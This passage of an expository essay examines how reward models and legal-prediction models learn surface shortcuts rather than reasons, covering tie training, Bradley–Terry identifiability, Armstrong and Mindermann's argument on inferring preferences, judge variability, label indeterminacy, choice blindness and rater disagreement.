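The researchers tested this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Some features, including price, distance and rating, determined which hotel was better. Others, such as the building's age and lobby size, were irrelevant but almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

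| Training data | Same correlation in the test | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

Training with ties raised accuracy by more than 22 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering accuracy on the usual test. Ties with little contrast in the irrelevant features raised it only to 77%, so more data alone does not explain the larger improvement. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

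In *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that some ties are much more useful than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. The researchers therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of ties, and keep the ties with the largest gaps between the two answers' scores. With 500 ties selected this way, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties.

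They also tried a task with real chatbot answers, in which the safer answer was always the preferred one. They inserted emojis so that safer answers usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. The model reached 68.4% accuracy with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties, so it made many mistakes even with selected ties.

In both papers, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant because they had added them. With natural answers, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and the same surface features may influence that judgment. A reader commenting on the blog post raised the case where even careful judges can see only how good an answer looks. The researchers agreed that pairs judged equally good could then reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but could not make its judgment better than that of the careful judges.

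### Do larger models and broader pretraining help?

The weighted-evidence example suggests that a better model could help by reading the reason more accurately. If its reading were right 95% of the time instead of 90%, the reason's weight would be ln 19 = 2.94, and the two surface features would no longer outweigh it. But a better model may also detect more surface features. Three independent features that are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 4.16, which would again outweigh the reason.

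Early scores on HANS improved with model size and with the amount of training text. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports scores of 50%, no better than guessing, for a tiny version of BERT, 51% for the base version and 57% for the large one. RoBERTa-large, which is about the size of BERT-large but learned from much more text, scored 76%. However, the scores for BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each come from a single training run, and the experiment with 100 BERTs showed how much HANS scores can vary between runs.

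Pretraining, the broad training a model receives before it learns a particular task, has also helped in image recognition. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers, which learn whatever separates the classes, with generative ones, which learn what the examples in each class look like as a whole. Pretraining an ordinary classifier on 1.2 million labeled pictures made it more robust on photographs of faces, but still less robust than a generative classifier trained from scratch.

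Large general-purpose models also rely on surface regularities. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about pictures, and even the best models at the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not encountered but reduced their overall performance.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in chatbots from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". To trace such failures to their source, they studied Tülu 3, whose training data is public. About 250 of its training examples correct false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those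 examples reduced the error, as did adding examples that accepted true premises.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same example answers. Murray and colleagues measured three unintended habits in each version, including giving very short answers to questions in Malay. The smallest version showed the habits most consistently, but all three versions had learned them to a significant degree.

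In *Shortcuts or Memorisation*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 368 new items, so that the models could not have memorized the answers, and deleted the nouns. All eight models kept more of their performance on items written in the style of a familiar benchmark than on items without its verbal cues. The advantage reversed when the researchers deleted the small grammatical words that carried the cues. This shows that the models can use these cues when information is missing, but it is weaker evidence that they would follow the cues when the meaning of a complete sentence contradicts them.

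Pretraining can also introduce preferences that the labels do not contain. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed as the researchers added data, and most of it closed after about 100,000 preference pairs. With a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even then. In the underlying language models, the difference between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size.

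## How much can a record of decisions reveal, even in principle?

A network's bias toward easy features explains some shortcuts, but removing that bias would not ensure that the network learned the reasons behind past judgments. Even an ideal learner, with unlimited computing power and no bias toward any kind of feature, could find every rule that reproduces the recorded verdicts and still have no basis in the record for choosing among them when they disagree about a new case.

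### One precedent, with and without its reason

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference. Lawyers do this every day, but the philosopher John Horty notes in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) that the logic is hard to state. Horty developed two models of that logic, both of which describe a case as a set of factors. In the result model, a precedent binds later courts only through its facts and its outcome. In the reason model, the court's stated reason for its decision also binds them.

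Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates the models with disputes over taking animals on a plane. Suppose an airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog, and she sues for discrimination. The dog is an assistance animal (p1) and is on a leash (p2), and both factors favor her. The dog also poses a safety or hygiene risk (d1), which favors the airline. The court finds for the passenger and gives p1 as its reason. Later, another passenger sues over an assistance dog that poses the same risk but is not on a leash, so the new case has only p1 and d1.

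Under the result model, a precedent decides a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has every factor that favored the winner and no additional factor for the loser. The second passenger's case lacks the leash, so it is weaker than the first, and the court may decide it either way.

Under the reason model, the first court ranked its stated reason above everything on the losing side, so p1 outranks d1. In the new case, only d1 favors the airline. A ruling for the airline would rank d1 above p1 and contradict the precedent, so the passenger must win.

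| Facts of the new case | If only the result binds | If the reason binds |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance dog, leash, risk | passenger wins | passenger wins |
| Assistance dog, leash, no risk | passenger wins | passenger wins |
| Assistance dog, no leash, risk | open | passenger wins |
| Assistance dog, no leash, no risk | open | passenger wins |
| Any other dog (four combinations) | open | open |

A training label that records only "passenger wins" leaves out the ranking of p1 over d1. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) define this missing information precisely in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, where they treat a body of precedents as a classifier, a function from facts to verdicts. In their translation, a bare result labels the facts of the actual case, while a stated reason labels a smaller case with only the factors in the reason and those favoring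 the losing side. In this example, the smaller case contains only p1 and d1, and the first court never heard it.

Counting the possible rules shows how much this extra label helps. Three factors allow eight combinations of facts, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that give a verdict for every combination. The verdict alone in the first case leaves 128. If the learner also knows which side each factor favors, so that adding a factor for the passenger can never turn her win into a loss, only 14 rules remain. The court's reason reduces them to 6. Most of the reduction comes from knowing the direction of the factors, which is not in the label either. Even the result model therefore gives the learner much legal knowledge that a model trained on raw text would have to get from somewhere else.

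With more factors, a single verdict settles very little. CATO's 26 trade-secret factors, 13 for each side, allow about 67 million combinations. If a plaintiff wins with four factors against two, the result alone settles 2⁹ × 2² = 2,048 of them. If the court gives one of the four factors as its only reason, the precedent settles 2¹² × 2² = 16,384. That is eight times as many, but one combination in 4,096.

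More verdicts can make up for missing reasons. If another court decides a case with only p1 and d1, its verdict shows directly how the two rank. If the record included verdicts on every possible combination of considerations, the reasons would add nothing about outcomes. The verdicts would still not show which consideration a court relied on when either of two would have been enough. Courts also decide only the disputes that people bring to them, which may never include the informative combinations that Bench-Capon could generate at will for his invented benefit.

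### When the stated reason is itself uncertain

Real judgments rarely present their reasons as neatly as p1. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, discusses *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for the drink Lynchburg Lemonade. By his analysis, the plaintiff had taken security measures and had a unique product, but others could work out the recipe. The plaintiff won. Suppose in a new case the plaintiff took security measures, but the product is not unique and others can work out how to make it. Under the result model, *Mason* doesn't settle whether the information counts as a trade secret, because uniqueness may have been needed to outweigh the ease of working out the recipe.

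Bench-Capon reads the court's reason more broadly, as showing that security measures by themselves outweigh ease of copying, because the court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed how easily others could duplicate the recipe. That reading is plausible, but the court weighed ease of copying against "the evidence tending to show the existence of a trade secret", which could include uniqueness. A learner with the full text would still have to interpret the court's reason before using it as an extra label.

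Later courts can also change the reason attributed to a precedent. In the airline example, a court that wants to rule against the second passenger could reinterpret the first case as depending on both the assistance dog and the leash. Mullins gives a real example from English law. Under an old doctrine, employers were not liable when one employee injured another, and the House of Lords avoided it by limiting earlier precedents to employees engaged in the same activity.

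Mullins proves that if courts could reinterpret a precedent's stated reason without limit, the reason model would collapse into the result model. Each court could expand the reason until it included every factor that had favored the winner, and then only the facts and the outcome would be binding. He defends the reason model by arguing that such reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling. It removes a ranking of reasons from the law, whereas distinguishing a precedent adds one, so reinterpretation needs a separate justification. He also thinks that repeated use of a reason in related cases makes that reason harder for a later court to narrow. If he is right, the value of a stated reason as training data depends partly on what later courts did with it.

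Some records contain inconsistent decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes two trade-secret cases in which the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product could be reverse-engineered. In the first, the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders but won. In the second, the plaintiff had a stronger case, having disclosed nothing and been deceived by the defendant, but lost. A third case with all four factors would be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the two precedents require opposite verdicts. Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by looking at which court decided each case and when. A data set of only facts and outcomes lacks this information, so a model trained on it could only treat the conflict as noise.

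### Two reward functions, the same comparisons

Preference labels leave a similar gap. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts each choice from the difference between two answers' scores, so the labels don't limit the score difference between answers that no chain of comparisons connects. Suppose raters compare serious answers to a question only with other serious answers, and humorous answers only with other humorous ones. Adding 10 points to every humorous answer's score would not change the predictions for any of these comparisons. But a chatbot trained to maximize the new scores would learn to joke, even if everyone would have preferred a serious answer.

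The gap can also appear when the comparisons are connected. Suppose that in every training pair, one answer's lead in quality equals its lead in length. Consider three reward functions that weight quality and length differently. The table shows the probability each assigns to the better answer in two pairs.

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Training pair: better by 1, longer by 1 | New pair: better by 1, shorter by 1 |
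|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three functions have the same penalty on the training data, however many pairs there are. In the earlier example from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, quality and length were only partly correlated, so two equations determined the two weights. Here the two equations are identical and determine only the sum of the weights. An ideal learner would have to treat all three functions as possible, but a real network will settle on one for reasons unrelated to what the raters valued.

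Some results are more optimistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true ones, apart from an added constant. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many similar results for data that follow the Bradley–Terry model. These theorems don't contradict the table, because they require comparisons that cover the relevant differences between answers, and the training pairs in the table never separate quality from length.

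The 2024 paper adds that the compared answers should be fairly close in reward. The model predicts that raters choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 points and 99.995% when it is 10. In either case, raters would probably choose the better answer in all or nearly all of a hundred comparisons, so the data could hardly distinguish the two gaps.

Even with full coverage, a learner can recover only the scores that generate the raters' choices, which are the "true" scores in these theorems. If long answers reliably impress raters more than they should, those scores include a bonus for length, and a perfect learner will recover that bonus too.

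### What people want and how they err

To remove the bonus, a learner would have to know that it comes from a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behavior alone can never show this. They describe a person with two components: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, p(R) = π, which is what the person would do in each situation. They assume the learner already knows π perfectly, so more observations wouldn't help because the learner can predict all of them.

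Many pairs of p and R produce the same policy. Take a rater who usually picks the more accurate answer but picks the less accurate one when it is much longer. At least five explanations fit all of this rater's choices:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Sensibly, except that great length is misleading |
| Exactly the answers the rater picks | Perfectly |
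| The opposite of whatever the rater picks | As badly as possible, every time |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores all wants |
| Inaccurate answers | By doing what the rater in the first row would do with the opposite wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate pairs. A perfect maximizer of some reward function behaves just like a perfect minimizer of its negative. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner −p, which, given a reward function R, does what p would do given −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two reversals cancel.

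A system that only has to imitate the rater can ignore the difference between these explanations. The difference matters when the system is supposed to do better than the rater, for instance by choosing the accurate answer where length would mislead a person. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that without further assumptions, no strategy is safe, because for any strategy, some reward function that fits the behavior makes the system's shortfall at least half the worst shortfall possible.

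Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose simpler ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not help rule out a rater who wants bad answers and always fails to get them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the rater's choices is a million bits long. Any explanation that pairs a reward function (the rater's wants) with a planner (which includes the rater's biases) also reproduces the choices, once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The explanation that the rater is perfect adds only a short rule to the shortest program, rewarding whatever the program picks. It is therefore about as short as any explanation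 can be, as are the other two degenerate pairs.

Favoring simple explanations helps a learner find the calculation that produces a rater's choices, but it does not show which part of that calculation is the rater's goal and which part is the mistake. The explanation "wants accuracy, misled by length" compresses thousands of choices into a few words. A degenerate explanation can use the same compression by including the entire calculation and describing its output as what the rater wants.

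Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation would have to account for such details. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, since the sensible explanation and its reversed version are about equally simple. The argument has one technical loophole, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but they would have to know that explanation first.

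The argument applies to judges as well as raters. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, judges' rulings varied with legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The rulings alone could not show whether the judges were aiming to favor certain defendants or were trying to apply the law and failing. Calling it a failure requires the legal standard, which comes from outside the record of rulings. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be without a further assumption.

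Saul Kripke describes a related puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in the past answers shows that the person should now say 125 rather than 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Knowing every answer the person is disposed to give would not be enough either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and calling an answer a mistake presupposes the rule. Kripke's skeptic goes further and doubts that there is any fact about which rule the person meant. A model trained on verdicts faces the milder problem that a finite set of verdicts fits many rules.

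### Assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is no cause for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A learner with some of these could infer the rest from behavior.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the Bradley–Terry model treats choices as noisy. The model also assumes that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. This rules out a rater who always picks the worst answer, so reward models don't face the full problem of inferring what people want from their choices. But the model treats all error as random, so it counts a systematic error as something people want.

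The same choices can support different conclusions, depending on how we assume raters are biased. Suppose raters prefer a longer answer to a shorter one 73% of the time, which implies a score gap of 1 point. If length doesn't bias them, the longer answer is better by 1 point. If the extra length adds 1 point to the score they give, the answers are equally good, and if it adds 2, the shorter answer is better. Some researchers have estimated preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, but they had to decide in advance which forms the biases could take. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

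### Chosen experiments and prior knowledge

A learner that can choose its questions can learn more than one that receives a fixed record. In the example where quality and length always go together, the learner could ask raters to compare equally good answers of different lengths, and their choices would show how much weight they give to length. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing a perfectly rational agent in a sufficiently varied set of environments removes this type of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that result but note that it depends on the agent being rational. Without that assumption, the competing explanations can all still fit the agent's behavior, however many environments are added.

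Experiments can still help identify errors if people accept modest assumptions. Researchers could give raters an hour instead of a minute to check two answers. If the raters then stop choosing the long, inaccurate answer, most people would conclude that they wanted accuracy all along. That conclusion assumes that time and checking improve judgment, which is hard to doubt here but less obvious in questions of value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing arguments for one of the answers, so a considered judgment can depend on which arguments a person happens to hear.

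Language models also start with much more than a record of verdicts. Their pretraining text includes statutes, textbooks, complaints about misleading answers and people's accounts of their own mistakes. If a model has learned from this text that an assistance dog counts in a passenger's favor, it doesn't have to infer this from case results. A strict skeptic could reply that writing is behavior too, and that treating it as evidence of what people want assumes they usually mean what they write. That assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality. A more practical difficulty is that models also pick up unwanted assumptions in pretraining. For example, Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced differing preferences for "freedom" and "love" to the underlying language models.

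### When recovery is provable

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a learner can separate genuine considerations from surface features under certain conditions. They assume that a small number of hidden variables, such as accuracy, tone and length, generate each text. They aim to recover the genuine variables, which they call bias-free, and train a reward model only on those. Their method recovers the information in the bias-free variables as a group, possibly in scrambled form, so the reward model still has to learn from preference labels how much each consideration counts.

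The first theorem covers a known bias. Someone must name the unwanted feature and measure either it or a stand-in, such as the number of words. The measurement must take at least two values, and a change in its value must noticeably shift every hidden variable that depends on it. The text must also determine the hidden variables uniquely. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a learner can then isolate the hidden variables that are statistically independent of the measured feature.

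Defining "bias-free" as "independent of the measured feature" is demanding. If longer answers in the data also tend to be more complete, completeness is not independent of length. Protecting against length bias under the theorem then means discarding completeness too, even though raters may rightly care about it.

Ng and colleagues tested this version. In one experiment, users suggested an answer to a question, and the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to some responses so that agreement usually went with correctness in training. They weakened or reversed that link in the tests. In the least favorable test, their method chose the better response 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a similar experiment with shoe reviews, where praise went with color and criticism with size in training, the corresponding figures were 60%, 31% and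 49%. The method clearly reduced reliance on the planted features, but its accuracy was well below what the theorem's ideal conditions might suggest.

Another theorem covers the case where nobody has identified the biases but different raters can be compared. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, caution and length, and another to accuracy, caution and flattery. Ng and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the variables the raters share, here accuracy and caution, if the raters' weights vary enough. The proof assumes that the raters are identified and that each gives a numerical score, which is a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus noise. Many preference data sets contain only choices.

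The shared variables are the genuine ones only if two more conditions hold. Every rater must respond to every genuine consideration, because a consideration that even one rater ignores is not shared. There must also be no surface feature that all the raters respond to. Ng and colleagues regard both conditions as necessary, since a learner could not distinguish such a feature from a genuine consideration. If every rater gives at least a little credit for length, the method recovers length as one of the shared variables, and adding more raters with the same habit will not remove it.

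## Do the human labels contain the reasons?

A model that learns to favor long answers may be copying a habit its raters share. Judges may have similar habits, and legal theorists argued about them long before anyone trained a model on rulings.

### How much depends on the judge

Formalists hold that a ruling follows from the law and the facts, so any competent judge should reach the same one. Montesquieu described the judge as the mouthpiece of the law. Realists reply that general rules rarely decide a particular case, so the judge's own outlook helps to decide it. Many theorists take a position in between. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) cites jurists of different schools who think that at least 90% of cases are easy, which leaves discretion for the rest. A record of rulings contains legal reasons and some mistakes if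 the formalists are right, and also reflects the judges' own outlooks if the realists are.

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested the two views on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where a child should live after the parents separate. A language model first turned each judgment into a list of features, such as what each parent asked for, what the child wanted, and whether a parent lived near the school. He then trained a separate model for each of 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. If judges are interchangeable, the general model should predict each judge's rulings about as well as the model trained on that judge alone.

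Zambrano's headline figures are a macro-F1 of 92.85 for the best single-judge model and 82.63 for the best general one. These come from different test cases, 63 rulings by one judge and 2,376 by many others. It is fairer to test both models on the same judge's held-out rulings, which he also did, with three learning methods:

| Learning method | Judges whose own model beat the general one | Average advantage (macro-F1 points) |
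|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | 3 |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 6 |

The single-judge models usually scored higher than the general model, although none trained on more than about 660 rulings. But each judge's test set had only 62 to 165 rulings, so individual scores are unstable. For the judge with the 92.85 score, a second run with a different mix of training examples gave 86.54, below the general model's 88.59 on the same rulings.

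Siblings are a more serious problem. Each child has a separate ruling, so the 13 judges' 6,962 rulings come from only 3,807 cases, and siblings share most of the listed features. Watson and colleagues kept claims from one judgment in the same set, but Zambrano does not report doing this with siblings. If he split them at random, a single-judge model could be trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, while the general model was not trained on any ruling about that family. The judges also sat in different cities, so their models may have learned the practice of a court or the circumstances of local families. With random forests, the models of four other judges predicted one Caen judge's rulings better than that judge's own model did.

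Even a real difference between judges may come from the weights they give to the same proper reasons, rather than from a shortcut. French law lists considerations that a judge may take into account, including earlier arrangements, the child's wishes and each parent's capacities, but does not rank them. Zambrano chose this area because it leaves judges so much discretion, and most of the features in his models of individual judges are considerations of this kind.

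He also found that removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes lowered the general random forest's score by 18 points, while removing the features for parental behavior, such as abuse and neglect, did not lower it. He contrasts this with the importance such behavior should have in law. However, abuse by the father appears in only 6.9% of the rulings and abuse by the mother in 2.1%. Abuse could therefore be decisive whenever it arises and still have little effect on the overall score, much as age did in Bench-Capon's invented benefit.

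Mahari and Lera predicted judges' rulings without using any facts of the case. They assembled 112,312 civil cases from US federal trial courts, which assign cases to judges at random, and confirmed that the mix of case types each judge received was consistent with random assignment. They then counted the well-known precedents each judge had cited in the first tenth of their cases, compressed the counts into 30 numbers, and trained a model to predict the judge's later rulings from them. On test cases split evenly between wins and losses for the plaintiff, the model's most confident predictions were right more than 65% of the time.

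For most judges, the effect was too weak to detect. Of the 224 judges with enough test cases, 22 were significantly more predictable than chance, while luck alone would produce about 11. After a correction for testing so many judges, 6% to 8% remained. Mahari and Lera conclude that a small group of judges systematically relies on factors outside the case.

The citations may reveal when and where a judge worked rather than a personal bias. Two of the most informative precedents in civil rights cases date from 1986, and both make it easier to end a lawsuit before trial. A judge who cited them early in a career must have been working after 1986, and plaintiffs' win rates have declined over time in most types of case. Random assignment within a court does not remove differences between courts or decades, and Mahari and Lera acknowledge that a judge's court probably affects the citations. The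 citations may also reflect a judge's view of how readily to end a weak case, which is a view about the law and not necessarily a prejudice.

### Outcomes that do not decide the merits

Mahari and Lera discarded the cases whose outcome was listed as unknown, which were probably private settlements. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues note in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024) that legal claims usually settle before trial.

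Suppose the delivery firm pays the van driver £3,000 and he withdraws his claim. In Watson and colleagues' tribunal data, this would be a "loss". A model would learn from it that workers dismissed without a hearing lose, although the firm may have paid because it expected him to win. The "non-violation" labels given to inadmissible cases in the European human rights data are similarly misleading.

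Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, use the term label indeterminacy for cases where the outcome of interest is unknowable because someone intervened. For example, nobody finds out whether a defendant who was refused bail would have returned for trial, or how a court would have ruled on a case that settled. Leaving settled cases out doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining cases are not a random sample of disputes. Even if hard cases have a right answer in principle, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, a settlement does not record it.

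Steging and Zbiegień's experiment concerns appeals at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most of the cases they studied, and a few go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, whose decision is final. They treated the Grand Chamber's view as the truth to predict, so the label of every other case is uncertain. They trained the same type of language model on fair-trial cases from before 2015, using nine ways of handling the Chamber rulings, and tested it on later cases. The table shows results for four of the nine ways. A score of 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

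| Treatment of Chamber rulings in training | 34 Grand Chamber cases | 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as recorded | −4.7 | 14.4 |
| Relabeled to match the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Left out | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| Left out, with extra weight on Grand Chamber cases that resemble Chamber cases | 23.1 | 1.2 |

A model trained on the labels as recorded, which is the usual practice, had some ability to predict Chamber rulings and none to predict Grand Chamber rulings. The experiment can't show which treatment of the labels is best, because it had only 34 test cases and scores varied by almost 20 points between training sets. It does show that the choice matters to individual applicants. For one ordinary Chamber case, the estimated probability of a violation was 0.93 when a single judge's vote was enough to label a case a violation, and 0.02 when the researchers trained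 only on unanimous Chamber rulings.

Part of that gap may come from a change in the label proportions. The researchers balanced violations and non-violations before relabeling, so counting one judge's vote as a violation would tilt the training data toward violations and raise the estimates generally. They also did not test settlements, where more information is missing. With a Chamber ruling, we at least know what the Chamber decided, so the label is uncertain only for someone who wants to predict a higher court's decision.

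### Reasons composed after the choice

Written judgments state the court's reasons, but they don't necessarily describe what moved the judge. As Valvoda and colleagues explain, judges have to justify their decisions so that the public can understand, accept and challenge them. A judgment can do this well and still leave out something that influenced the decision, as when the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

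Psychologists have found similar gaps outside the courtroom. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 report by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by describing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. A model trained on those choices would learn to favor the pair on the right, while training on the explanations would teach it about differences that did not exist.

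In choice-blindness experiments, people explain a choice they did not make. In the original 2005 experiment, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% remained undetected after the experiment had ended, and some of the reasons people gave fitted only the face they had rejected.

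A computerized version in Singapore, reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had a similar detection rate of 16.9%. Participants' preferences also shifted toward the faces they thought they had chosen, though the shift lasted minutes rather than days. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer products and moral decisions. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones.

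However, silence is poor evidence that people did not notice a swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of color photographs and swapped eight choices per person. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps immediately. When later told about the trick and asked which trials had been manipulated, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at these swaps, as they had at the reported ones. Many participants had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the odd pictures were part of the experiment. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so some failures to notice may be real.

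These results weaken the claim that people don't know what they chose, but they do much less to show that stated reasons are good evidence. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for the swapped picture, even though all of them said they had noticed swaps. People can produce a plausible justification on request, whether or not they believe it. Ordinary explanations can still be true, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what caused the choice.

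Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers and had to justify some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page showed the rejected answer as the one the worker had selected. In 91% of the 200 swaps, workers wrote a justification without objecting. One worker had chosen a hesitant answer that correctly linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

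Wu argues that swaps corrupt the training signal whether workers miss them or notice and keep quiet. The experiment's finding applies to written justifications, which can fit an answer that the writer rejected a moment earlier. It does not show that the labels are corrupted, because the workers made their choices before the swap and ordinary labeling projects do not swap answers.

### Why raters disagree

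Other evidence does raise doubts about the labels. Wu's workers agreed with the existing labels for their pairs only 56% of the time. The developers of that data set agreed with their raters 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Low agreement limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose each rater has the same chance q of picking the answer that most people would prefer. Two independent raters then agree with probability

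q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 63% implies that q is about 0.75, so a model that always knew the majority's preference would match only about 75% of individual labels. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same model would match only 63%. A low score can therefore result from disagreement among raters or from a poor model.

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously released only combined ones. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes. One pair could have several:

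| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than careless rating. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and their classifications agreed only moderately with each other. A rater who wants more detail and one who mistakes length for thoroughness would give the same label.

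Only one of those raters is making a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes labels given for invalid reasons, which training and clearer guidelines can often reduce, from genuine variation between people, which they can't and shouldn't remove. A taste for detail is a good reason if the instructions ask which answer the rater finds more useful, but following it is an error if they say to prefer brief answers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly recommends treating disagreement as information when a task calls on people's own beliefs and experience.

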